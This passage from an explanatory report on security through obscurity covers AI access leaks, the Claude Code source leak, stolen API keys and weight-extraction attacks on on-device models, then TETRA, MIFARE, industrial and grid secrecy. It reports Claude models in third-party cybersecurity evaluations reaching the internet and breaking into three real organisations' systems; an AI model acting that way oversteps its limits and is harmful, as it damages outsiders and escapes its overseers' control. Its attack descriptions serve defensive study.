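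Hiding the address was weak protection because someone could guess it. Kyars (2026), a blogger, points out that a properly designed system refuses access to someone who guesses a sensitive address. The server should have checked whether this contractor had permission to use this model, but it apparently accepted him because he had permission to use something else. With the right check in place, Anthropic could have published the address without exposing the model.

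The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group gained use of the model but not its weights, and that Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. A developer can end this kind of loss by withdrawing access, but the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story later in April. Anthropic replied that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests that its own monitoring had missed the group. Although a programme with few users should be easy to watch, these requests came through a vendor's environment and looked harmless. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its inquiry.

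David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. That is plausible. He also said that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. A state would have the motive and the skill, but nobody has offered evidence that one got in, so this claim is a guess.

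### The source code of Claude Code

Developers also give secrets away by accident. On 30 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of its programming assistant Claude Code on npm, a public site that developers use to install software. Companies usually scramble closed code before they ship it, but this release included a source map, a debugging file that links the scrambled code to the original. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that contained the full source. The Hacker News (2026) puts the source at more than 512,000 lines.

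Anthropic blamed human error in packaging, withdrew the version and promised measures to prevent a repeat. By then, users had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

The leak exposed the harness, the software around the model that tells it how to use tools and sets some limits on what it does, but no weights, credentials or customer data. Roy Paz of LayerX Security says in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) that the code could reveal details of Anthropic's internal systems and help sophisticated attackers work around its safeguards. Axios instead stresses the commercial loss, because the code contained dozens of seemingly finished features that Anthropic had not released.

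Paz's concern about the internal systems is reasonable, but the harness was never a good place to keep a secret, because it runs on customers' computers, where they can take it apart. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered it, and an earlier version had exposed its source in February 2025. This is the case Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind when they wrote that nobody can keep a widely distributed system secret. A limit in the harness can stop the assistant from deleting the wrong folder, but a dishonest user can remove that limit, so Anthropic has to stop him with checks on its own servers.

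Only days before, Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos. A single news story can completely expose the existence of an unreleased model. Anthropic would have revealed the model at launch anyway, so it lost a few weeks of surprise.

### Stolen API keys

An API key is a long random string that a customer's program sends with every request. The server looks up the key's account, charges it and applies its permissions. The server usually can't distinguish the customer's requests from those of somebody who copied the key.

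Nobody can guess such a string, so thieves look for places where customers have left one. Fishbein, who works for the security company Intezer, searched for keys on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. She and a colleague found 647 keys for AI services. About 62% were for Google's Gemini, and most of the files were Android apps into which a programmer had written the key. MITRE uses this mistake as an example of security through obscurity.

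About 99.5% of the keys no longer worked. Fishbein suspects that providers search VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them automatically, but many of the files were old enough that the owners could have replaced the keys for other reasons. Still, a provider can cancel a key in seconds and issue another.

Keys on badly protected servers are more useful to a thief, because the owner often doesn't know that anyone else is using them. Fishbein's team scanned about 4,500 servers that ran 11 kinds of AI software. Some were gateways similar to LiteLLM that held working keys for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These gateways let the team list the available models without a password. One offered 35 models, and several offered only Claude. If such a gateway also accepts requests from strangers, a thief doesn't need to see the key. The gateway adds it to his requests, and the owner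 pays for them.

Agents make this worse because they need access to many systems. Customers use a program called Langflow to build groups of agents, and they often write the keys for AI services, databases and Slack into the same workflow. All of the Langflow servers confirmed by Fishbein's team had a flaw that attackers began exploiting within 20 hours of its disclosure. Someone who breaks into one of these servers gets the credentials for everything the agents can reach.

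Intezer sells security products, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. Its scan also doesn't show how common these mistakes are among all customers. But a few careless customers are enough to undermine restricted access. If one of 40 vetted companies leaves its key in a shared file, the server can't distinguish whoever finds it from a trusted user.

A developer can limit the damage from a stolen key by accepting each key only from the customer's own network, or by making keys expire after an hour. Both measures still work if the thief knows about them, although neither stops someone who has taken over a computer inside the customer's company.

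People can sometimes get access without stealing it. Fishbein describes resellers that accept cryptocurrency without checking anyone's identity and then pay for an ordinary account on the buyer's behalf. The developer can ban the account when it detects misuse, but it doesn't have the buyer's name, and the buyer can cheaply get another account.

### Test environments and office software

Evaluators may need a model with reduced safeguards to find out what it can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from an outside company's test environment, or while interacting with one, and then broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open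 internet. The same partner had built all four, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), so one supplier's mistake can appear in several places at once.

OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", but the environment's isolation depended on the security of a link kept for installing software packages, and that link failed.

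Attackers can also get in through ordinary office software. In October 2026, news outlets reported that Cathedral, a security start-up, had broken into some of Anthropic's systems as part of a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Its staff spent several days looking for a way into Anthropic's own software, then turned to business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies, where Cathedral's AI agents got in within 12 hours.

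The agents reached sales, human resources and IT systems containing meeting transcripts, salaries and some customers' contact details. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* adds that they saw Slack messages about advanced AI models. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

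Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a company's security is "capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with". That was true of the salaries and the Slack messages, but Cathedral did not reach the source code or the weights. Separate protection for the weights probably helped, but the case is weak evidence of that because Anthropic ended the intrusion so quickly. Losing the messages is more worrying than it may seem, because they could reveal research methods, as OpenAI's internal forum did in 2023.

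### Models on the customer's own hardware

Some developers want to run a closed model on a phone, where it answers faster and the user's data stays on the device. Others have customers, such as banks, that insist on keeping the model on their own premises. In both cases a potential thief owns the hardware and can practise attacks in private, as Aitel said of ordinary software.

A trusted execution environment, a sealed area on the device, could protect the weights, but on most phones and PCs it is too small and slow to run a whole language model. Researchers have therefore proposed that the sealed area do the light work and give the heavy multiplications to the ordinary graphics chip, which the owner can observe. Before handing over a table of weights $W$, the sealed area disguises it as $\widetilde{W}$. The chip multiplies its input $X$ by $\widetilde{W}$, and the sealed area removes the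 effect of the disguise to get the correct result, $XW$.

The disguise has to be cheap to remove. Adding an unrelated random number to every weight would hide them well, but undoing it would take the sealed area as much work as the original multiplication. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that seven published schemes all use one or more of four cheaper tricks. They shuffle the columns of the table ($\Pi$), stretch or shrink each column ($D$), change a small fraction of the entries ($S$), or add a mask with a simple repeating structure ($L$). Every combination of the four comes down to

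$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

None of these tricks properly hides each column's direction. Suppose a private model has the columns (3.1, 4) and (5, 0.2), and its developer made it by fine-tuning a public model with the columns (3, 4) and (5, 0). The device halves the first column, doubles the second and swaps them, so the owner sees (10, 0.4) and (1.55, 2). The second number in (10, 0.4) is 0.04 times the first, close to the ratio of 0 in the public column (5, 0). In (1.55, 2), it is 1.29 times the first, close to the ratio of 1.33 in (3, 4). The owner can use these matches to put the columns back in order and estimate their original lengths. With hundreds of numbers in each column instead of two, the match is much more certain.

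The attack by Zhou and colleagues first removes the added mask by comparing several disguised versions of the same table. It then matches the columns to the public model and corrects the remaining errors by fine-tuning on a dataset at most 1% the size of the original training set. The researchers tested the attack against five of the published schemes and the combined form, using four small models of 86 million to 1.54 billion weights that sorted text or images into categories.

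| What the attacker used | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| The real weights | 91% |
| Disguised weights, with the new attack | about 90% |
| Only the public model and the same small amount of data | 63% |
| Disguised weights, without undoing the disguise | about 40% |

The last row helps explain why the schemes seemed secure. An attacker who naively used the disguised weights did worse than one who ignored them. Like the jailbreak defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, the schemes failed when the attack accounted for how they worked.

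Changing the disguise frequently can make the weights easier to recover. Several of the schemes choose new random settings every few rounds, but the weights underneath stay the same. Each new disguise therefore gives the attacker another view of them and may reveal parts that an earlier one hid. The attack needs at least four matching views to remove the added mask. A developer that never changed the disguise would deny the attacker those extra views, but would also give the attacker unlimited time to study a single one.

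Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes both the rows and the columns. It takes about as long to compute as the best earlier scheme, and it reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62%, roughly what an attacker could achieve without the disguised weights. But they tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting that attack to the new design, and they don't claim that the disguise is secure in general. In one of the nine tests, the copy was still right 67% of the time, compared with 51% without the disguised weights.

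The result doesn't automatically apply to large models that write text, or to a model trained from scratch, since the attack relies on a related public model. Newer graphics chips with their own sealed areas might avoid the problem, but many devices don't have them. For now, a developer that puts a model on other people's devices should assume that a determined owner can copy it, and keep its most dangerous or valuable models on servers.

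### Why exposure grows with connections

The risk of a leak grows with the number of partners, just as the risk to a hidden defence grows with the number of attempts on it. If each of 50 partners has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. With ten partners it would be about 10%, and with 200 it would be about 87%. The 1% is illustrative, since nobody publishes a reliable figure. Partners also have suppliers of their own. Mercor's customers didn't choose its software packages, and many may not have known it used LiteLLM.

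Leaks are not independent, because partners use the same packages, cloud services and contractors. Suppose half of each partner's 1% risk comes from its own mistakes and half from a package that all 50 use. The chance of at least one leak falls to about 23%, but there is now a 0.5% chance each year that all 50 leak at once, which would practically never happen if leaks were independent. A developer that checks its partners one at a time could easily miss this shared risk.

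The developer can reduce the risk by having fewer partners or more careful ones. Halving the number of partners to 25 lowers the risk from 39% to 22%, and so does halving each partner's chance of a leak. Neither is easy for a company that makes its money by connecting its model to as many businesses as possible. The developer has more control over what each partner receives. If five of the 50 partners hold the weights and the other 45 have only accounts, the chance of losing the weights through a partner is about 5% a year. If one of the accounts is compromised, the developer can close it.

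## What happened when other infrastructure relied on secret designs?

AI companies have sold closed models for only a few years, which is too short a time to show how well their secrets will last. Makers of police radios, transit cards and industrial controllers began relying on secret or little-known designs decades ago, and outsiders have since reverse-engineered many of them.

### TETRA, the police radio standard

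TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a digital radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted in 1995. Police forces, ambulance services and armies in more than 100 countries use it. So do ports, railways and power companies, some of which send commands to their equipment over it. ETSI published most of the standard but gave the encryption algorithms only to approved manufacturers, who had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and protect their radios against reverse engineering.

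| Cipher | Intended users | Stated key | Effective key |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | Companies and infrastructure worldwide | 80 bits | 32 bits |
| TEA2 | Police and emergency services in Europe | 80 bits | 80 bits |
| TEA3 | Police and emergency services elsewhere | 80 bits | 80 bits |
| TEA4 | Companies, though hardly anyone adopted it | 80 bits | 56 bits |

The information in the last column was not public for more than 25 years. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes how the three researchers, who work at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, extracted the first three ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. They called the flaws they found TETRA:BURST.

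The researchers found the radio's software on amateur radio forums, but Motorola had encrypted the part that contained the ciphers. Only a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed area that RAND recommends for model weights, could decrypt it. The researchers used a bug in the radio's command interface to run their own code on its main processor, then took over the second processor, which contained the sealed area. They still couldn't look inside it, so they measured how long its operations took.

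The sealed area used AES, a cipher whose design is public. Early in the calculation, AES combines each input byte $c$ with a byte $k$ of the secret key and looks up the result in a table of 256 entries. The researchers could remove the first 32 entries from the processor's fast memory, which made a lookup slower whenever

$$c \oplus k < 32$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means flipping each bit of $c$ where the matching bit of $k$ is 1. In one measurement, the slow values of $c$ were 32 to 63, so the first three bits of $k$ had to be 001. Repeating the test on all 16 bytes gave 48 of the key's 128 bits, and a more complicated version gave the rest. Response times reveal an AI provider's prompt cache through the same kind of leak.

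### What the TETRA ciphers concealed

TEA1 takes an 80-bit key and squeezes it into a 32-bit register before using it. Each value of the register corresponds to $2^{48}$ different keys, so the attacker has to try only

$$\frac{2^{80}}{2^{48}} = 2^{32} \approx 4.3 \text{ billion}$$

possibilities. He can recognise the right one because TETRA networks often send a message four times, encrypted differently each time, and the right key turns all four into the same text. An ordinary graphics card tried every possibility in 52 seconds. At that speed, a full 80-bit search would take about 460 million years.

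Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, defended the design in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said export rules had required a weaker key, and that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue later broke TEA1 on a laptop from 1998, according to Crypto Museum, a website about the history of encryption. Even a computer 1,000 times slower than the graphics card would need only about 14 hours to break it.

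The researchers called the reduction a backdoor. ETSI (2023) rejected the word in its reply to the disclosure and pointed to the export rules. Crypto Museum reports that one of TEA1's developers said the reduction was clearly visible in the specification. But only manufacturers and a few others could read the specification, and customers thought they were buying 80-bit encryption. Alich, Askeland and colleagues note in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that an openly stated 32-bit key would have met the export rules just as well. This seems the strongest criticism of ETSI, because it holds whether or not anyone meant to spy on users.

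Another flaw affected all the ciphers. A TETRA radio encrypts a message $m$ by combining it with a stream of bits $s$, which depends on the key and the time. It learns the time from the base station, but has no way of checking that the broadcast is genuine. An attacker with a false base station can therefore turn the radio's clock back and make it use the same stream for a second message, $m'$. Combining the two encrypted messages cancels the stream:

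$$(m \oplus s) \oplus (m' \oplus s) = m \oplus m'$$

If the second message is a routine one whose content the attacker can guess, he can work out the first.

This flaw was in the public part of the standard, where anyone could have found it. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy around TETRA discouraged researchers from looking. They also mention that the equipment was hard to get, which may have mattered as much.

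A third flaw exposed the radios' identities. The researchers needed about 16 seconds on a graphics card to break the scheme that hides them. Midnight Blue's conference slides, *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), suggest that someone could unmask covert police units by spreading cheap receivers around an area.

Murgatroyd told Zero Day that apart from TEA1, none of the flaws involved the secret algorithms. That is true of the clock attack, but Meijer and colleagues say the identity flaw and another flaw in how radios log on become apparent only to someone who has the algorithms.

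The secret designs weren't all weak. Midnight Blue found no serious weakness in TEA2. TEA3 contained an odd lookup table in which two inputs give the same output. A cryptographer told Zero Day in 2023 that he expected a published attack within about a year. Alich and colleagues later found a second oddity: the part of TEA3 that holds the key repeats after roughly $2^{40}$ steps, whereas a better design could have reached $2^{80}$. This short cycle would allow a faster attack on about 75% of keys if the cipher's time counter had at least 32 bits, but it has only 29. They found no practical way to break TEA3.

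### What the repair involved

Midnight Blue reported the flaws to the Dutch authorities in December 2021 and waited until July 2023 to publish, so that manufacturers could prepare updates. A software update could make radios check for a clock that runs backwards, but a network stays exposed until its last radio has the update. TEA1 can't be fixed without making radios incompatible. To switch to another cipher, an operator must update or replace every radio, with no secure transition period, and Meijer and colleagues expected this to be infeasible for many networks.

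ETSI had already introduced three new ciphers in 2022, and at first kept them secret too. Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended secrecy, but he answered "I don't know" when the interviewer asked why ETSI didn't publish the ciphers anyway.

In November, ETSI (2023) reversed its position and announced that its members had agreed to publish all the old and new ciphers, because public scrutiny can uncover flaws before a cipher is in wide use. The specifications came out in 2024. Alich and colleagues used them to report that the new TEA7 takes a 192-bit key but gives only 56 bits of protection, which a power company can now find out before it buys the radios.

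In 2023 ETSI had recommended end-to-end encryption, a second layer on top of the radio's own, to users of TEA1. Midnight Blue examined a popular version of it and published the results in August 2025. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) lists what the researchers found, including:

- One option for the second layer uses AES with a 128-bit key but cuts its effective strength to 56 bits. If a graphics card could test these keys as fast as TEA1's, 10,000 cards would need about a day.
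- Some networks support both TEA1 and TEA3, and use one key for both. Cracking it through TEA1 also opens the TEA3 traffic.
- Attackers can inject false messages, since radios accept some unencrypted traffic even on encrypted networks.
- ETSI's repair for the clock attack doesn't work.

Murgatroyd had said in 2023 that reading messages was very different from sending false ones, which authentication should prevent. The researchers' third finding is that an attacker can inject messages whether or not the network authenticates its radios.

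Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* quotes reporting that it isn't clear how many users know they have the weaker option. Murgatroyd replied, in heise online's *Digital public authority radio*, that the supplier and the customer choose the algorithm and that ETSI doesn't know which key lengths they use. But a customer can hardly choose well when the details of the second layer are available only under a non-disclosure agreement.

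### A false alarm on Taiwan's high-speed railway

In the clearest recent case of a TETRA network failing, a false emergency signal stopped four trains on Taiwan's high-speed railway on 5 April 2026. The failure apparently didn't involve breaking a cipher. Prosecutors charged a 23-year-old student in October (Focus Taiwan, *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains*, 2026).

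According to *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年* (張, 2026), a university student got a Motorola radio and the codes for a high-speed railway's network and user groups from a friend. He programmed the codes into the radio, guessed an individual radio's identity number from experience and held down the alarm button for three seconds. The control centre's system automatically passed the alarm on to nearby trains, whose drivers braked. The delays totalled 48 minutes.

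An earlier account differs on how the student got the codes. Thubron's *A student halted multiple Taiwan bullet trains by spoofing the rail network's emergency radio signals* reports that he decoded them from the railway's own transmissions and that the friend supplied only some of them. In either case, the network treated identifying numbers as proof of identity. Outsiders got into Mythos through a similar mistake. According to SETN's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善*, the railway has since changed its radio identities and added encrypted identity checks and a way to detect registrations from unexpected places.

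### MIFARE Classic, the transit card

MIFARE Classic is a contactless card that NXP, formerly the chip division of Philips, has sold since the mid-1990s. London's Oyster card, the Dutch OV-chipkaart and many office passes used it. The card and reader authenticate each other using a shared 48-bit key and a cipher called Crypto-1, which the manufacturer kept secret.

The secret held for about 13 years. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hacker conference in Berlin that they had recovered most of the cipher from the chip itself. As they and two colleagues explained in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), they dissolved the plastic, polished away the chip's layers one by one and photographed each through a microscope. A chip repeats the same few kinds of logic gate, so software could recognise them in the photographs. The researchers then traced the wires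 between the cipher's gates. A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands recovered the cipher a few months later, mainly by studying the messages between cards and readers.

Crypto-1 was even weaker than its short key suggested. Each login is supposed to begin with an unpredictable number, but the card's generator had only about 65,000 states and ran through all of them in about 0.6 seconds. Its output depended on how long the card had been powered, so an attacker who controlled the timing could make the numbers repeat. In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (2008), the Radboud group recovered a reader's key in less than a second after one or two login attempts. With the key, an attacker could copy a card or restore his own to an earlier balance.

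NXP asked a Dutch court to block publication of the Radboud paper. The court refused in July 2008, citing freedom of expression. It added that any damage to NXP came from selling a flawed chip, not from the paper describing it.

Operators had to replace the cards, and sometimes the readers. London began issuing Oyster cards with a different chip in late 2009. In the meantime, a transit company could compare a card's balance with its central records and block a copy. That defence works even if everybody knows the cipher, but office door locks often have no such records to check.

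NXP also made a hardened version for customers who wanted to keep their old readers, but Carlo Meijer, who later worked on TETRA, and Roel Verdult broke it in 2015. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab found a hidden key in a compatible card from the Chinese manufacturer Fudan, and the key worked on every card of that type. Hotels and offices were still buying cards that used the original cipher, 16 years after its weakness became public.

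### Industrial control

Factories, pipelines and power stations use programmable logic controllers, small computers that open valves and start motors. Many of these controllers accept commands from any machine that can reach them over the network. Modbus, a common way of sending those commands, dates from 1979 and originally had no passwords or encryption. For a long time this seemed acceptable because plants were isolated from outside networks and few hackers knew how the equipment worked.

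This obscurity was looser than the kind the radios and cards relied on. Some manufacturers kept their protocols private, but the Modbus specification is public, so its main protection was a lack of outside interest. Plants gradually lost their isolation from the 1990s as companies connected them to office networks, often so that managers could see production figures and engineers could work remotely.

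The computer worm Stuxnet, which a Belarusian security company discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The plant wasn't connected to the internet, but the worm could travel on USB sticks and contractors' laptops. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings. Its makers had to know which controllers the plant used and how its centrifuges were arranged, so the plant's secrecy probably forced them to do a lot of intelligence work. The secrecy may also have hurt the defenders, who kept replacing broken centrifuges without knowing why they failed.

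The hackers who attacked Ukraine's electricity grid in December 2015 needed much less specialist knowledge. They got into three regional power companies with malicious email attachments and spent months collecting passwords. Then they used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The software translated each click into the right command, so the hackers didn't need to understand the underlying protocol.

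A second attack, in December 2016, cut off power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The malware, which the security company ESET named Industroyer, could send commands by itself in four industrial protocols, all of them published standards. In both years, crews restored power largely by switching equipment back on by hand, which did not depend on secrecy.

*OT:ICEFALL* (2022), a study by the security company Forescout, listed 56 flaws in equipment from ten manufacturers. Many were design choices, such as commands that required no password. Manufacturers and customers had often treated such choices as normal features, so many were missing from the public catalogues of flaws. About 74% of the affected product families had some form of security certification.

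Forescout also gave a rare estimate of how much work obscurity creates for an attacker. Its researchers needed between a day and two weeks to decipher a single private protocol, and five to six months for a complex system that used several. That much work would deter a casual hacker, but it is a small obstacle for a government, or for a criminal group expecting a large ransom.

Repairs are slow because a controller may run for 20 years, and replacing it can mean stopping the plant. Many operators instead put firewalls and monitoring around equipment they know is weak.

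### Why the weak designs lasted

Secrecy didn't create most of these weaknesses. Export rules shortened TEA1's key, MIFARE Classic had to be cheap, and much industrial equipment was designed when nobody expected an attacker on the network. In the 1990s, US export rules also weakened the encryption in web browsers that American companies sold abroad, usually by limiting keys to 40 bits. But that limit was public, so foreign banks knew the encryption was weak and could add stronger encryption of their own. Utilities that bought TEA1 radios weren't warned that the key had been shortened.

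Late discovery also made repairs more expensive. If a manufacturer sells a million devices a year, a flaw discovered after two years affects two million devices, but one discovered after 20 years could affect 20 million. By then, customers have also built other systems that depend on the old design, as NXP's customers did when they bought readers that supported only Crypto-1.

The developer of a hosted AI model avoids these recalls, but its customers, much like TETRA's, can't examine the safeguard they are trying to judge.

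### What the secrecy achieved

Murgatroyd said in 2023, fairly, that ETSI knew of no attacks on working TETRA networks, but he agreed with his interviewer that an intelligence agency wouldn't announce one. As with stolen model weights, the lack of known attacks is better evidence that criminals haven't succeeded than that states haven't. Still, even TEA1 stopped people from listening to police radio with a cheap scanner, as anyone could with the old analogue systems, and keeping ordinary criminals from listening in for twenty-five years had some value to the police.

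Publishing the flaws also helped attackers. Within a few years of the MIFARE papers, hobbyists could download free software to copy the cards. Midnight Blue released tools for studying TETRA radios along with its findings, though it held back the full identity scheme until December 2023 to give users more time. Publication does the most damage when customers can't repair the system. The disclosure put any power company that couldn't replace TEA1 in more danger, at least from people who hadn't already found the flaw.

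Some users had treated the secret cipher as only one layer of protection. Murgatroyd said that British users combined TEA2 with end-to-end encryption. If that encryption was strong, they lost little when TEA2 became public, since nobody has found a serious flaw in TEA2. Some of Saltzer and Schroeder's military contemporaries favoured a similar arrangement.

### Are these cases typical?

Three failures are weak evidence of how often secret designs fail, because people mainly hear about the ones that do. Suppose 30 out of 100 secret systems have a serious flaw and researchers examine 20 at random. They would find about six flawed systems and 14 sound ones. If they publish reports on all six flawed systems but only one sound one, because finding no flaw makes a less interesting paper, then six of the seven reports, or 86%, describe a failure, even though only 30% of the systems are flawed.

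But failures go unreported too. Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and found the flaw in TEA1, but did not intend to publish it. A government that broke the cipher would have had even more reason to keep quiet. TEA1 would have seemed to have stayed secret until 2023, although at least two groups outside the industry had already learned it. No one knows which of the two biases is larger.

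Designs that researchers chose to study before they knew what they would find are especially useful evidence. Midnight Blue got three such ciphers at once when it opened the radio: one was badly broken, one was strange but has survived so far, and one seems sound. This record is much more mixed than the headlines suggested, though three ciphers from a single standards body are a tiny sample. Alich and colleagues mention two more ETSI ciphers, A5/1 and GEA-1 for mobile phones, which also turned out to be weak after years of secrecy. These add less evidence than they seem to, because all five ciphers came from the same organisation and similar political pressures may have shaped them.

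Whether flaws in a secret design are discovered also depends on who looks for them. Meijer worked on both the MIFARE cards and TETRA, and Jos Wetzels worked on both TETRA and OT:ICEFALL. If so few people do this kind of research, many secret designs may remain unbroken only because nobody with the right skills has tried to break them. Their owners can't tell whether a design is secure or just untested, and the untested ones could be broken as soon as AI models make reverse engineering easy.

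Published designs also fail, as Murgatroyd pointed out. DES, which the US government published as a standard in 1977, had a 56-bit key. Critics said at the time that this was too short, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. By then, banks had known about the problem for two decades, and many were already moving to a stronger version that applies DES three times. TEA1's key was 24 bits shorter, which made searching for it about 17 million times easier, but most of its users learned of the weakness only in 2023.

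## How do electricity, nuclear power and payments use secrecy today?

Regulators in older industries still require companies to keep some information secret. They usually specify which facts to withhold and who may see them, and they add background checks, inspections or replaceable keys in case the facts leak.

### What the power grid withholds

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the transmission of electricity between states. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it removed some documents about energy infrastructure from public view. FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003) set up a procedure for giving access to people with a good reason to see them. The protected category is now called Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information, or CEII.

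The current rule, published in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that could help someone plan an attack. It doesn't cover a facility's general location. The fact that a substation stands outside a certain town is therefore public, but a study showing which three lines would black out the town if they failed together probably isn't.

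A company that wants FERC to protect a document must justify the protection, propose how long it should last and, where practicable, file a public version with the sensitive parts removed. FERC can grant protection for up to five years and renew it. When the period ends, the document stays non-public until an official decides to release it.

The rules for access depend on who wants the information. An owner can get information about its own facility, and a landowner can, without signing anything, see detailed plans of a project that crosses his land. Most other outsiders must explain in writing why they can't do their work without the document, and agree to use it only for that purpose. FERC's *Non-disclosure Agreements* bind recipients even after the document's protection lapses, and let FERC audit those recipients.

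The rule, which FERC has not updated since 2016, applies only to information that federal agencies hold. In ISO-NE's *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026), six grid operators and eight utilities complain that they constantly exchange the same kind of data with one another under inconsistent rules. A power-flow model, which simulates how electricity moves through the lines, usually includes parts of neighbouring regions, so someone refused data by a strict operator may be able to get the same data from a less strict neighbouring one.

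New York's grid operator alone handles between 1,421 and 2,461 requests for such information a year, or roughly six to ten every working day. Recipients don't have to certify that they follow the required security practices. In 2022 hackers stole transmission data and model files from Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that works for many utilities. So many people hold copies that it would be unwise to assume a hostile government lacks the data. The request procedure is more useful for keeping the data from casual attackers and recording who received it.

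The petitioners want outsiders to ask the grid operators first and go to FERC only on appeal, which would serve the petitioners' interests by giving the industry more control over who examines its plans. But they concede that researchers and companies building power plants need quick access, and that excessive secrecy could obstruct them.

### Who may touch the grid's computers

Most of the grid's protection comes from rules about people and equipment, which anyone can read. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and they become mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them. NERC's *CIP-004-7* covers staff and contractors with access to the more important control systems. The utility must:

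- confirm each person's identity and check seven years of criminal history, repeating the assessment at least every seven years,
- grant access only to people who need it, and check every quarter that everyone with access has an authorisation on record,
- remove a departing employee's remote access and unescorted entry within 24 hours,
- change any shared passwords the person knew, normally within 30 days.

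NERC also restricts access to information about these systems. It counts a person as having access only if they can both obtain and use the information. A technician who can copy an encrypted file but doesn't have the key therefore doesn't count, so a utility can store records with a cloud company without vetting everyone who works there.

Utilities don't always apply the rules well. GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs* summarises federal audits that found gaps in how utilities check and revoke access. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026) reports that auditors also found AI tools inside the protected networks. Utilities generally controlled these tools but varied in how they handled the tools' access. Criminal record checks don't apply to programs, so utilities have to limit what the programs can reach.

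The strictest duties apply only to systems above certain thresholds, and companies can misjudge whether their systems meet them. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, describes a case in which outside firms controlled several operators' power plants from one point. Together the plants were important enough for stricter rules, but each operator had rated its own share as low impact. Georgoulis reports in *CIP Roadmap* that NERC expects the grid to depend increasingly on low-impact systems.

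The current standard for managing supplier risk is CIP-013-2, which took effect on 1 October 2022 according to LADWP's *CIP-013 Supply Chain Cyber Security Risk Management Plan* (2024), the plan of Los Angeles's municipal utility. Texas RE's *Supply Chain Risk Management* lists what a utility must address when it buys equipment or services, including how the vendor will report its own security incidents and known flaws, how it will give notice when one of its employees should lose access, and how the utility will check that software updates are genuine. CIP-013-2 binds the utility, not the vendor, so a utility can comply by having and following a plan even if the vendor breaks its promises.

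FERC's *Order No. 912* (2025) found gaps in the supply-chain standards and gave NERC 18 months, until March 2027, to propose changes. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) separately approved 11 revised standards in March 2026. Ontario's grid operator, IESO, expects the next versions of the personnel and supply-chain standards in 2028 (*Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates*, 2026). A correction can therefore take years to reach the equipment.

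A US presidential order of 26 August 2026 also gave the Department of Energy more direct power, allowing it to block purchases of foreign-produced grid equipment that it considers a security risk. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) reports that the order also covers software, maintenance and remote access. According to Mondaq's *DOE Seeks Public Comment On Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026), the department can require owners to isolate or remove equipment they already use, and must publish detailed rules by 24 December.

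It is hard to tell how well all this works. NERC received only one report of a qualifying cyber incident for 2025 (RTO Insider, *CIP*, 2026). That could mean good security, poor detection or a narrow definition of an incident.

### Nuclear plants and the insider

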